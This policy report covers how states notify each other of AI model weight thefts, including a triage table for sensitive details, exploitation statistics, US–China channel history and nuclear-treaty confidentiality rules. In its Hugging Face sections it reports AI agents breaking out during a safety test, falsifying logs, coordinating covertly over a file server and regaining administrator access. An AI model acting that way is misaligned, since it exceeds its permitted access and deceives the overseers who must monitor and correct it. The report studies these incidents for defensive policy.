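# Protecting sensitive security information when states notify each other of AI model weight breaches

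## What a weight-breach notice is and why its contents are sensitive

A weight-breach notice is a message in which one state tells another state, or an international body, that someone has gained unauthorised access to an AI model's weights or copied them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers produce them through a long and expensive computation called training, after which anyone with the weights, suitable chips and fairly ordinary software can run the model. A thief who copies the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can run it out of the developer's sight and retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

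After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the weights, and nobody can be sure of recovering every stolen copy. The closest comparison is with developers who publish their weights on purpose. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, notes that after publication, developers can see far less of how people use or misuse their systems. A developer can see no more of how a stolen copy is used. Other states have an interest in hearing about a theft because the thief may use the model against them.

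There appears to be no treaty on weight breaches. The nearest rules come from other fields and include two treaty articles. Article 6 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) lets a state withhold information that would endanger its security. Article 11 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) governs when the World Health Organization passes one state's report to others. Applying either article to stolen weights is reasoning by analogy.

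### How the news travels, and what it contains

A developer that discovers a weight breach, or learns of one from an outsider, normally tells the government of the state where it has its headquarters. That government, the notifying state, then decides whether to tell other states. The developer knows how the intruder moved through its systems, and the state may know from police work or espionage who the intruder was. A notice can combine both kinds of information, which makes it potentially more sensitive than either alone.

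A state writing a full notice would identify the model and what it can do, since a recipient will prepare differently for a model that finds software flaws unaided than for one that mainly drafts text. It would state when the thief gained access, when the weights were copied and when the breach was discovered. It would explain how the thief got in, such as through a stolen password, a bribed employee or a software flaw, perhaps with indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as network addresses, that others can search for in their own systems). It would list what the thief copied, which may be all or part of the weights and sometimes the code needed to run them. Finally, it would report what the developer and the authorities have done since, such as blocking that way in or asking cloud companies to watch for the stolen model.

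### Four harms

Disclosing these facts can help someone carry out another theft. Suppose a notice names the remote-login product the intruder used to get in and the flaw in it. Other developers run the same product, and some will need days to install the fix. Anyone who sees the notice during those days has a method of attack and a fair idea of whom to try it on. This is the copycat risk, and what evidence exists on it comes from attacks other than weight theft.

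A notice can also reveal weaknesses in the sending state's defences. For example, an official trying to be candid might explain that the national cyber agency missed the copying for eleven days because its sensors do not cover traffic leaving through a certain commercial cloud. The developer can close its own security hole within hours, but the gap in the sensors will probably last much longer, and it also leaves ministries and power companies exposed.

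A notice can reveal an intelligence source without mentioning one, so even a careful drafter may expose a source by accident. If the notifying state writes that the thieves discussed a sale on 3 March, and only four people took part, the thieves can work out that either one of them is an informer or someone was listening. A software patch cannot undo this, and the informer may be harmed.

The fourth harm is to the company. A notice might give the size of the stolen files so that others can look for transfers of that size. But a two-terabyte file, at one byte per number, implies a model of about two trillion numbers, and a rival can use this to estimate what the model costs to run. The company may have kept that figure secret for years. Because the company did not write the notice and may have had no say in it, developers have a reason to tell their own governments less.

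### The US–China incident channel

As of December 2026, the most prominent arrangement that could carry such notices is a channel between the United States and China, though what is publicly known about it comes mainly from an announcement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised it on 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Sedensky (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Bessent*, that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

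President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to the idea at their Washington summit later that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has one sentence on it: the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. A separate US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue was to hold its next exchange by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel in its own readout.

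From the start, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger a message or what each side would send, as Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted. Bessent gave slightly more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He said each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents connected with its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which worked from the official text. He also said the two governments were still creating the channel.

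Under that wording, a theft from an American developer could qualify, since the stolen model is American. It is less clear whether officials would count a theft as "serious" before anyone has used the model, and outside experts have given examples of other kinds of incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Similar breaches had happened recently. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings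 Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A weight theft is a deliberate attack *on* an AI developer and may hurt nobody for months, so it fits none of these descriptions well until the thief uses the model.

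Neither government appears to have named an operator for the channel. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported before the talks that Bessent would lead the US delegation, but that is a negotiator's role and leaves open who would answer a message at night. Triolo thought the work would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

No public rule covers how the channel handles sensitive information. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in periods of heightened tension, but that its durability would depend on how such information is protected. This is one analyst's expectation about an arrangement that may not yet be running, but it is plausible. A government that finds its first detailed notice in a newspaper, or in the hands of an attack team, will send a less detailed one next time or none. Trump had already indicated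 limits on what he would share, telling reporters after the September summit, "I'm not looking to open it up", because the United States was ahead. Weight theft makes the problem worse than the accidents the experts had in mind, since the state receiving the notice may be the one that American officials suspect of ordering the theft. If that state did order it, even the date of discovery would be useful to it.

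The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November added warmer language about AI but, as far as the public record shows, nothing on how the channel will work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were a good thing, but when asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington he announced "joint guardrails", but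 KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content, timing or application. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA later reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Military contacts have moved further. Days before a fourth Trump–Xi meeting, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) listed a two-day session of a crisis-communications working group in early November and slow work on a memorandum about preventing accidents between the armed forces. Those talks concern ships, aircraft and the risk of unsafe encounters.

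### What developers must tell governments

According to Triolo, before either government can notify the other, each needs a domestic system that makes its large AI companies report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin, writing in October 2026, found that neither country had one that would supply the necessary information. No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The White House accord on super intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets deadlines. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is drafting reporting mechanisms for breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator, and someone else would have to make its recommendations binding. In China, the state has wide powers over technology firms but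 divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the best technical people work in private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records.

A shortage of testers also makes notification harder, because the notifying state has to explain what the stolen model can do. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US federal testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. A government without its own tests would have to repeat the developer's description of the model's capabilities.

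The European Union has gone furthest towards a reporting duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. On a plain reading, theft of weights alone is not on the list. The code of practice that accompanies the Act, which developers sign voluntarily, fills much of the gap. Signatories commit to sending a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the exfiltration (copying out) of model weights. A developer that has not signed could argue that it need not report a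 theft until one of the listed harms occurs.

The EU AI Act has already been put to use in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code that they receive. It also lets them exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. Of the rules on developers' reports, this one comes closest to governing a notice between states.

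California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law expressly covers unauthorised access to weights and their exfiltration, but only if death or bodily injury results. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The Office may pass them to the federal government but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. These risks overlap heavily with the four harms.

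New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted theft of weights as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, so a theft that has injured nobody may no longer count under the amended definition. New York's general freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as information whose release would weaken the computer security of the company that shared it.

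If nobody has yet been hurt, an American developer that has signed the European code may have to report a theft of its model weights to the EU under AI law, but not to the US government. Defence contracts or securities rules may impose other duties. Otherwise, the US government would depend on the company's goodwill or its own agencies to learn of the theft, which it might have to warn other states about.

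## Which details of a theft help defenders and which help the next thief

An official who receives a developer's account of a weight breach must decide what to do with each fact in it before drafting a notice. The same paragraph may give a network address that every other developer should search for immediately and mention a sensor that is still broken. Sending the whole paragraph would expose the sensor, but withholding it would keep the address from people who need it.

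### Four questions for each detail

No government appears to have published a procedure for sorting the facts of a weight theft. The one below is an inference from ordinary software security, where vendors, researchers and agencies have long argued over how much to say about a flaw and when. For each detail, the official asks:

1. Who can act on it, and what would they do?
2. Has everyone who has the weakness fixed it?
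3. How many other developers have the same weakness?
4. Could a thief have learned it without the notice?

The official leaves out any detail that no recipient can act on, even if it looks harmless, and normally includes details that recipients can act on and that expose no weakness, such as which model the thief took. The difficult details concern weaknesses that other developers share and have not yet fixed, because describing them warns potential victims but also informs potential attackers. The official can usually send the specifics to the people who can fix the weakness and a general description to everyone else.

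The specifics of the remote-login flaw described earlier, which other developers share and have not yet fixed, are useful to the vendor, which can write a fix, and to other customers, who can switch the product off in the meantime. The vendor and the other AI developers that run the product should hear them the same day, by phone if necessary. A foreign ministry can do little with more than "a flaw in remote-access software, fix expected this week", so its notice can stop there. If the thief had instead found a storage folder that one employee left open by mistake, only the developer would need to close it, and "a storage error, since corrected" would be as much as other states could use.

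These four questions deal mainly with copycat risk. A detail can pass all of them and still point to an informer or give away a trade secret, so the official also has to check each remaining detail against the other harms. The official has to check details in combination too. "A software flaw" and "early March" are each vague, but if only one vendor issued an urgent fix in early March, a reader could identify the product from the two phrases together.

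The table applies the questions to ten details that a full notice might contain. It assumes that the developer discovered the theft a few days ago and has fixed the vulnerability in its own systems, but other developers have not yet checked theirs.

| Detail | Who can act on it? | Has everyone fixed the weakness? | How many developers share it? | Could a thief know already? | Suggested handling |
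|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Cyber agencies and testing institutes | No weakness involved | One | The thief does; others may not | Tell recipient governments |
| Capabilities | Defenders of likely targets | No weakness involved | Several have similar models | Mostly, if the model is on public sale | Describe the attacks it could assist; omit ways of drawing out dangerous abilities |
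| Dates | Developers, who can search their logs for the same weeks | No weakness involved | Any that the same thief tried | The thief knows when it copied the files, but perhaps not when anyone noticed | Give the period of access; keep the discovery date vague |
| Category of entry route | Every developer | Rarely | Most | Yes | Include |
| Specific flaw | The vendor and its customers | Often not for days or weeks | All that run the product | Sometimes | Vendor at once; customers with a fix or workaround; others later |
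| Indicators of compromise | Network defenders at developers and cloud companies | No weakness involved | Any that the same thief tried | The thief knows its own tools, but not that defenders have spotted them | Send quickly to defenders, with limits on sharing |
| Gaps in monitoring | The organisation with the gap | Often not for months | Unknown | Probably not | Leave out; turn into a general recommendation |
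| Insider involvement | Other employers and the police | In part, once the person loses access | All | Yes, as a method | Say that an insider took part; give the name only to police |
| Amount copied | Analysts judging whether the thief can run the model | No weakness involved | One | The thief does; rivals do not | Say "all" or "part"; omit file sizes |
| Containment | States and cloud companies that can help | Depends on the measure | Varies | In part, since blocked accounts stop working | Give completed steps and requests for help; omit planned steps |

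A notification can describe the entry route by broad category, such as a software flaw, stolen login details, a compromised supplier, an insider or physical access to the machines. Any competent thief already knows these routes exist, but knowing which one worked helps other developers decide whether to spend the next week checking software or reviewing who has access to the weights.

Indicators of compromise lose value quickly, because a thief who learns that defenders recognise a network address can switch to another. This is a reason to send them to a small group of defenders within hours, before the thief notices, and to publish them later, when the thief has probably moved on anyway.

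If the stolen model is unreleased, a foreign cyber agency can judge the threat only from the description of what the model can do. Unlike a model on public sale, it has an internal name the agency won't recognize, and nobody outside the company has tested it.

### How often attackers follow a published flaw

The case for withholding the specific flaw rests on the risk of copycat attacks, which is easiest to measure in ordinary software. Public flaws normally receive an entry in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The security company VulnCheck lists flaws that attackers have used and compares the earliest evidence of an attack with the date of the catalogue entry. The counts below come from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which covers flaws with newly found evidence of attack.

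| Earliest evidence of attack, counted from the CVE date | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before that day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

For the flaws in the top row, attackers were at least as quick as defenders, and secrecy would have protected nobody. The flaws in the next row worry a drafter most. Attacks on these began within a month of publication, while many customers were probably still installing the fix, and their share rose from 9% to 15%. The largest group, three in five of the flaws in the 2026 column, had no known attack until more than a month after publication. Most organisations had time to protect themselves from those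 flaws if they heard about them and acted, which is an argument for telling them.

Attackers are also getting faster overall. The median time from a vulnerability's catalogue entry to a known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that the catalogue date is not always the first public notice, so the top row probably includes some flaws that attackers had read about before exploiting them. The recorded date of an attack is also only the date of the earliest evidence for it, and a careful intruder may leave no evidence for months.

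More importantly, the table counts only flaws that attackers did use. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) put the 495 at 1.4% of the number of flaws catalogued in the same period. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 flaws under attack in those six months, and compared that with 82 on the list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The counts differ so much that each list probably misses many attacked flaws. Even so, the great majority of published flaws seem to attract no known attack, including many of the roughly 4,100 for which Flashpoint found attack code (19% of the 21,667 it recorded).

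A flaw named in a weight-breach notice would probably not share that low rate. Most catalogued flaws have no known victim, so attackers have to guess which ones are worth the effort. A notice would show them that this flaw had already let someone break into a frontier AI developer.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimated the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the vendor released a patch. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google counts from the patch and reports a mean, which a few very early attacks can pull far down, while VulnCheck counts from the catalogue entry and reports a median, so minus seven days does not contradict 80 days. Both companies sell security services, and neither designed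 its study to test whether publishing a flaw causes attacks.

The clearest copycat pattern in this material involves SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Google's investigators found at least two groups using a flaw in it before a fix existed and three more after Microsoft released patches in late July 2025. It is hard to say how much of that increase came from the wording of any announcement. An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch and see what changed, so the patch itself reveals much of what a vague notice leaves out. Once a fix is released, withholding the flaw's name from other states therefore protects very little.

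### What AI systems add

Attackers have traditionally needed skill and time to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack, which has helped protect defenders. AI can reduce both requirements. On 19 July 2026, during the series of security tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents noticed that the machine they were running on had a recent, publicly catalogued flaw. They fetched a published attack, adapted it to that machine and gained full control of it, according to OpenAI's technical report. This is one case, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the tests. The agents also started with a ready-made attack, which is more than any sensible notice would contain.

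The same intrusion showed what can happen when attackers share a method in full. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another on a file server. On 9 July one of them posted complete instructions for breaking into an outside application, and about five hours later agents were running their own code on it. Two days later an agent found a way to get files from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents were using it within hours, according to the evaluation organisation METR, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July agents running a different unreleased model used keys and code left behind by the earlier intruders to regain administrator access. These agents had the same tools and similar goals, so they would copy one another far more readily than rival criminal groups would, but the full instructions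 still removed most of the work for later attackers.

Broader data are less alarming. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 pieces of attack code for flaws catalogued in 2025, 16.5% better coverage than the year before, and linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which did not work or was misleading. For the first half of 2026, the company found signs of real attacks on 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI tools, about the same share as for flaws in general. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, and VulnCheck could confirm attacks on one. Garrity concluded that, so far, frontier AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

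Garrity's conclusion concerns the discovery of flaws. The problem with a notice is how fast someone can use a flaw that others have already found and described, and a low attack rate for AI-discovered flaws is little evidence of that speed. The VulnCheck data also stop in June, before OpenAI's agents adapted a published attack for their own use. A cautious drafter should assume that a capable group with a good AI model needs much less detail than it did two years ago, though public evidence does not yet show how much less.

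### When to tell and when to wait

People who favour early disclosure argue that defenders cannot protect themselves from a flaw they have not heard of, and that attackers may already know it. The top row of VulnCheck's table supports this argument for roughly a quarter of attacked flaws. A thief who has used a flaw against one developer may be trying it on others, so keeping it secret protects those developers only from additional thieves.

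In the Hugging Face case, a few matching details linked two investigations that had remained separate for four days after a public announcement. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not know that its own agents were responsible, contacted the company as a customer to ask about its data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The delay was partly because OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert about the later activity until 19 July.

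Waiting to share details makes the most sense when no fix or workaround exists. Other developers can then do little with the details except disconnect a product they may depend on, while a second thief could use them to choose targets. Waiting also makes sense when only the robbed developer has the weakness, since nobody else benefits from hearing about it. It makes much less sense once a patch is available or another group has started using the flaw.

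The choice is easier for weight theft because only a small number of companies hold frontier weights. SharePoint has so many customers that the only practical way to reach them all is a public warning. After a weight theft, a government can phone each company and the product's vendor, giving the specifics to nearly everyone with comparable weights at stake while keeping its notice to other states general. But those companies are competitors in several countries, and some may answer to the government suspected of the theft. A leak from any of them would give the specifics to a thief.

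### What OpenAI and METR published about Hugging Face

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and three investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published separate reports on the intrusion. No one stole model weights, but the reports are still useful examples because OpenAI, like someone writing a breach notice, had to decide how much to reveal about a break-in that began in its own systems.

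OpenAI named the software through which the agents escaped, a package server called Artifactory made by JFrog, and described flaws in it, giving the catalogue number of one. It published a log of events from 20 April to 20 July, timed to the minute. It also disclosed its own failures. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that intruders had gained administrator control of the server, but the incident response leaders did not understand that agents were using it to communicate. Finally, OpenAI listed its containment measures, which included disabling 311 message-board repositories, removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and locking down the model weights.

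According to the table above, a notice should leave out gaps in monitoring. OpenAI's decision to publish its own gaps is defensible because by late August it had removed Artifactory from the research environment where the tests ran, reported the flaws to JFrog and worked with JFrog to check the patches. Other developers that run similar tests could learn from the missed alerts.

The episode also shows how easily an official can mark a weakness as fixed too early. OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaw in the first hours of 6 July. Less than two days later, agents were reaching the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product. A notice that named the product on 6 July and called the matter closed would have been wrong, and it would have pointed the next thief to a product that was still vulnerable.

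OpenAI did not name the unreleased model that did most of the damage, but it gave details more useful to outsiders. The model was comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had been trained for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI also withheld the identity of "Organization 1", the service where the agents had stored files using login details that a user had exposed. This omission is harder to judge. The service had done nothing wrong, as far as OpenAI could find, and naming it might have hurt its business. But the account the agents used there was an excellent indicator of compromise that other companies could have searched for in their own logs. OpenAI could have sent the account details privately to companies at risk, but whether it did is not public.

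Forlini also found that OpenAI's report contained no code snippets and left out the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference earlier that month. She judged it notably less technical than Hugging Face's 29 July account, which included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and did not answer her question about them. The risk of copycats does not seem to justify that omission, because the instructions describe a test, and other developers could have used them to judge whether their own tests might go the same way.

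A company may also withhold information to protect its trade secrets, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood's 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed some 1,300 agent transcripts. Because the transcripts were so long, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their text, apart from a description of the scope and terms of the work. It limited them to thirty verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning, although their private report had more than a hundred, and cut some figures to protect intellectual property. The four questions would not have called for these cuts.

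The investigators compensated by marking where information was missing. They put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets, explained why part of one agent's name was absent, and stated on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether information was missing from the evidence or removed before publication. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* still called the access terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have full editorial independence. The objection has some force, since readers must trust the investigators about cuts they cannot see.

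### What US agencies published about distillation

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA published an advisory that is the closest recent example of a government writing about the loss of AI capabilities. It accuses six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This copies some of the better model's abilities but not its weights. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) records that the agencies labelled the advisory TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it.

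The U.S. advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American AI models gives more detail than is usual in such documents. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and which abilities it extracted. It describes resellers, called "transfer stations", that sell access to American models at a fraction of the official price and hide where requests come from. It reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies matched many of the methods to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and added four that the catalogue lacks.

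Publishing all this makes sense under the four questions. Model providers, cloud companies and resellers can all act on it, and there are too many of them to notify individually. No patch exists, because selling access to a model means giving customers its answers. The accused companies know their own methods, and others could already use the reseller market, so the agencies taught newcomers comparatively little.

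Publishing the detection advice is riskier. The agencies suggested looking for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately and for pools of accounts that behave alike. A distiller who reads this can build up each account's usage slowly, but slower accounts yield fewer answers per day. Signs like these are still worth publishing because evading them slows the attacker down. For a weight theft, the equivalent might be advice to watch for unusually large transfers out of storage, which a thief can evade only by copying the files slowly and staying in the system longer. Stating the exact threshold that triggers an alarm would let the thief avoid most of that delay.

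The agencies also recommended that providers give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. Distillers can now read that providers may do this, and SecureWorld noted that honest heavy users may also start to wonder whether their own answers are being degraded. The measure can still work because distillers don't know which accounts receive the worse answers, and the doubt may discourage some buyers. A notice on a weight theft could similarly say that cloud companies are looking for the stolen model without revealing how they would recognise it.

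The agencies said much less about who was responsible. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* contrasted the precise account of methods with the cautious attribution. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. An outside reader cannot tell whether the agencies lacked stronger evidence or held it back to protect a source. A state that received a weight-breach notice worded like this would have the same difficulty, and it would matter more because the state has to decide whether a criminal group or a government now holds the model.

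IC3 (2026), the FBI's internet crime centre, used a different form for a US advisory of 26 August on a hacking group called QTFY, publishing it with two files of indicators of compromise that defenders could load into their own systems. Such files help against an intruder who reuses servers and software. A weight thief might do that, in which case a list of addresses would help other developers more than several pages on the thief's methods. But a list would catch little if the attacker used new servers for every target, and defenders would then have to rely on descriptions of the attacker's behaviour.

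## What a state may withhold and what a recipient must keep confidential

No treaty covers weight breaches, so most governments can for now omit whatever they like from a notice. Anyone drafting rules for the US–China channel or a wider agreement will still have to decide what a sender may withhold and what a recipient must protect. Governments tend to reuse wording they have accepted elsewhere, and Article 6 of the CPPNM is a likely model because that treaty also deals with the theft of something dangerous.

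Article 6 qualifies a duty in Article 5. A state that learns of a theft of nuclear material must take "appropriate steps to inform as soon as possible other States" that it considers to be concerned. Where appropriate, it must also inform the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The notifying state therefore chooses its recipients, and the treaty does not list what it must tell them. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009), which put the text before the British Parliament, reproduces both articles in their current form.

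### CPPNM Article 6, clause by clause

The first sentence of paragraph 1 requires states to take "appropriate measures consistent with their national law" to protect information they receive in confidence, either from another party to the treaty or by taking part in an activity under it. The sender has to say that the information is confidential, because nothing in the article makes a notice confidential automatically. A sender who marks only an annex as confidential should not expect protection for the covering letter. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum standard. One ministry may keep a notice in a safe and log each reader while another emails it to forty people, and both could defend their measures as appropriate.

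The second sentence covers information that a party gives in confidence to an international organisation or to a state outside the treaty. It provides that "steps shall be taken" to protect the information but does not specify who must take them. The most likely reading is that the sender must first obtain a promise of confidentiality, because the treaty cannot bind a state that never joined it.

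The third sentence sets out the originator-consent rule, under which a party that has received information in confidence from another party may give it to third parties "only with the consent of that other State Party". The rule does not cover information a state receives from the IAEA itself. The treaty does not define "third parties", a phrase that plainly covers other governments and probably covers private companies. But a recipient could argue that a state-owned laboratory is part of the state, so sharing with it needs no consent.

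Under paragraph 2, a state need not provide information that its national law forbids it to communicate, or that would jeopardise its own security or the physical protection of nuclear material or nuclear facilities. Physical protection means the guards, barriers, alarms and procedures used to prevent theft and sabotage.

This exception excuses a state only from providing the sensitive information itself, so a government that cannot mention a broken sensor still has to report the theft. But in some cases the fact that a theft occurred might itself be sensitive. If police are watching a suspect who does not know the theft has been discovered, a government could argue that even a one-line notice would jeopardise its security, and Article 5 would then require nothing until the arrest.

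The exception also covers three of the four harms that a weight-breach notice can cause. Its wording on physical protection covers copycat risk, and because that wording is not limited to the sender's own facilities, a state could withhold a method that would work against a plant abroad. Its wording on state security covers intelligence sources and gaps in national defences. Paragraph 2 does not list harm to a company separately, so a state can withhold information on that ground only if national law forbids officials to share the company's secrets.

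Under a less prominent exception in Article 14, the treaty does not require a state to provide information about criminal proceedings if the suspect and the stolen nuclear material both stay in the country. A government might want the same rule for an employee who steals weights and is in custody at home, but it would be hard to apply because nobody can show that no copy of the file has left the country.

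### What the 2005 amendment changed

When governments adopted the CPPNM in 1979, its protection rules applied only to nuclear material in international transport. In July 2005 they extended the treaty to material in domestic use and storage, and to nuclear facilities. They made three changes to Article 6:

- In the second sentence of paragraph 1, they added states outside the treaty. The 1979 text mentioned only international organisations.
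- They added the third sentence of paragraph 1, on consent. The 1979 text had no rule on passing information on.
- They added nuclear facilities to paragraph 2.

The wording of the rest of the article did not change. Passing on a confidential notice therefore requires the source's consent only among states that have accepted the amendment. The amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). A state that joined the original treaty but never accepted the amendment has no such duty, so a careful sender checks which version binds the recipient.

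The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2008) quotes the consent rule in a short summary of the changes. The reason for the rule is harder to find. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006) reproduces the official records of the Vienna conference. The rule was already in the proposal that Austria and 24 other states had circulated a year before the conference. When the committee of all participating states reached Article 6, the chair noted that there were no comments and sent it to the drafters.

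Any debate about consent probably took place in the expert meetings that prepared the proposal between 1999 and 2003. Experts at one of those meetings recommended that the amendment cover a set of fundamental principles of physical protection (IAEA, 2001). The principles in the final text include confidentiality, under which states should protect information whose disclosure could weaken the security of nuclear sites.

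The treaty's wider scope may also explain the rule. A message about a weakness at a power plant can stay sensitive for years, while one about a shipment loses most of its sensitivity when the shipment arrives, so a state has more to lose if a recipient passes on the message about the plant. This explanation is an inference, but the reasoning would apply equally to weights, which a developer may keep on the same systems for as long as the model is in use.

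The lack of argument is encouraging for anyone who wants a consent rule in an AI agreement. The conference adopted the whole amendment by consensus, with the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan all taking part. A government gives up little by agreeing to a consent rule, since every state expects to send information as well as receive it. States with no frontier developers might see a weight-breach agreement differently, because they would nearly always be recipients.

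### Nuclear accidents and nuclear terrorism

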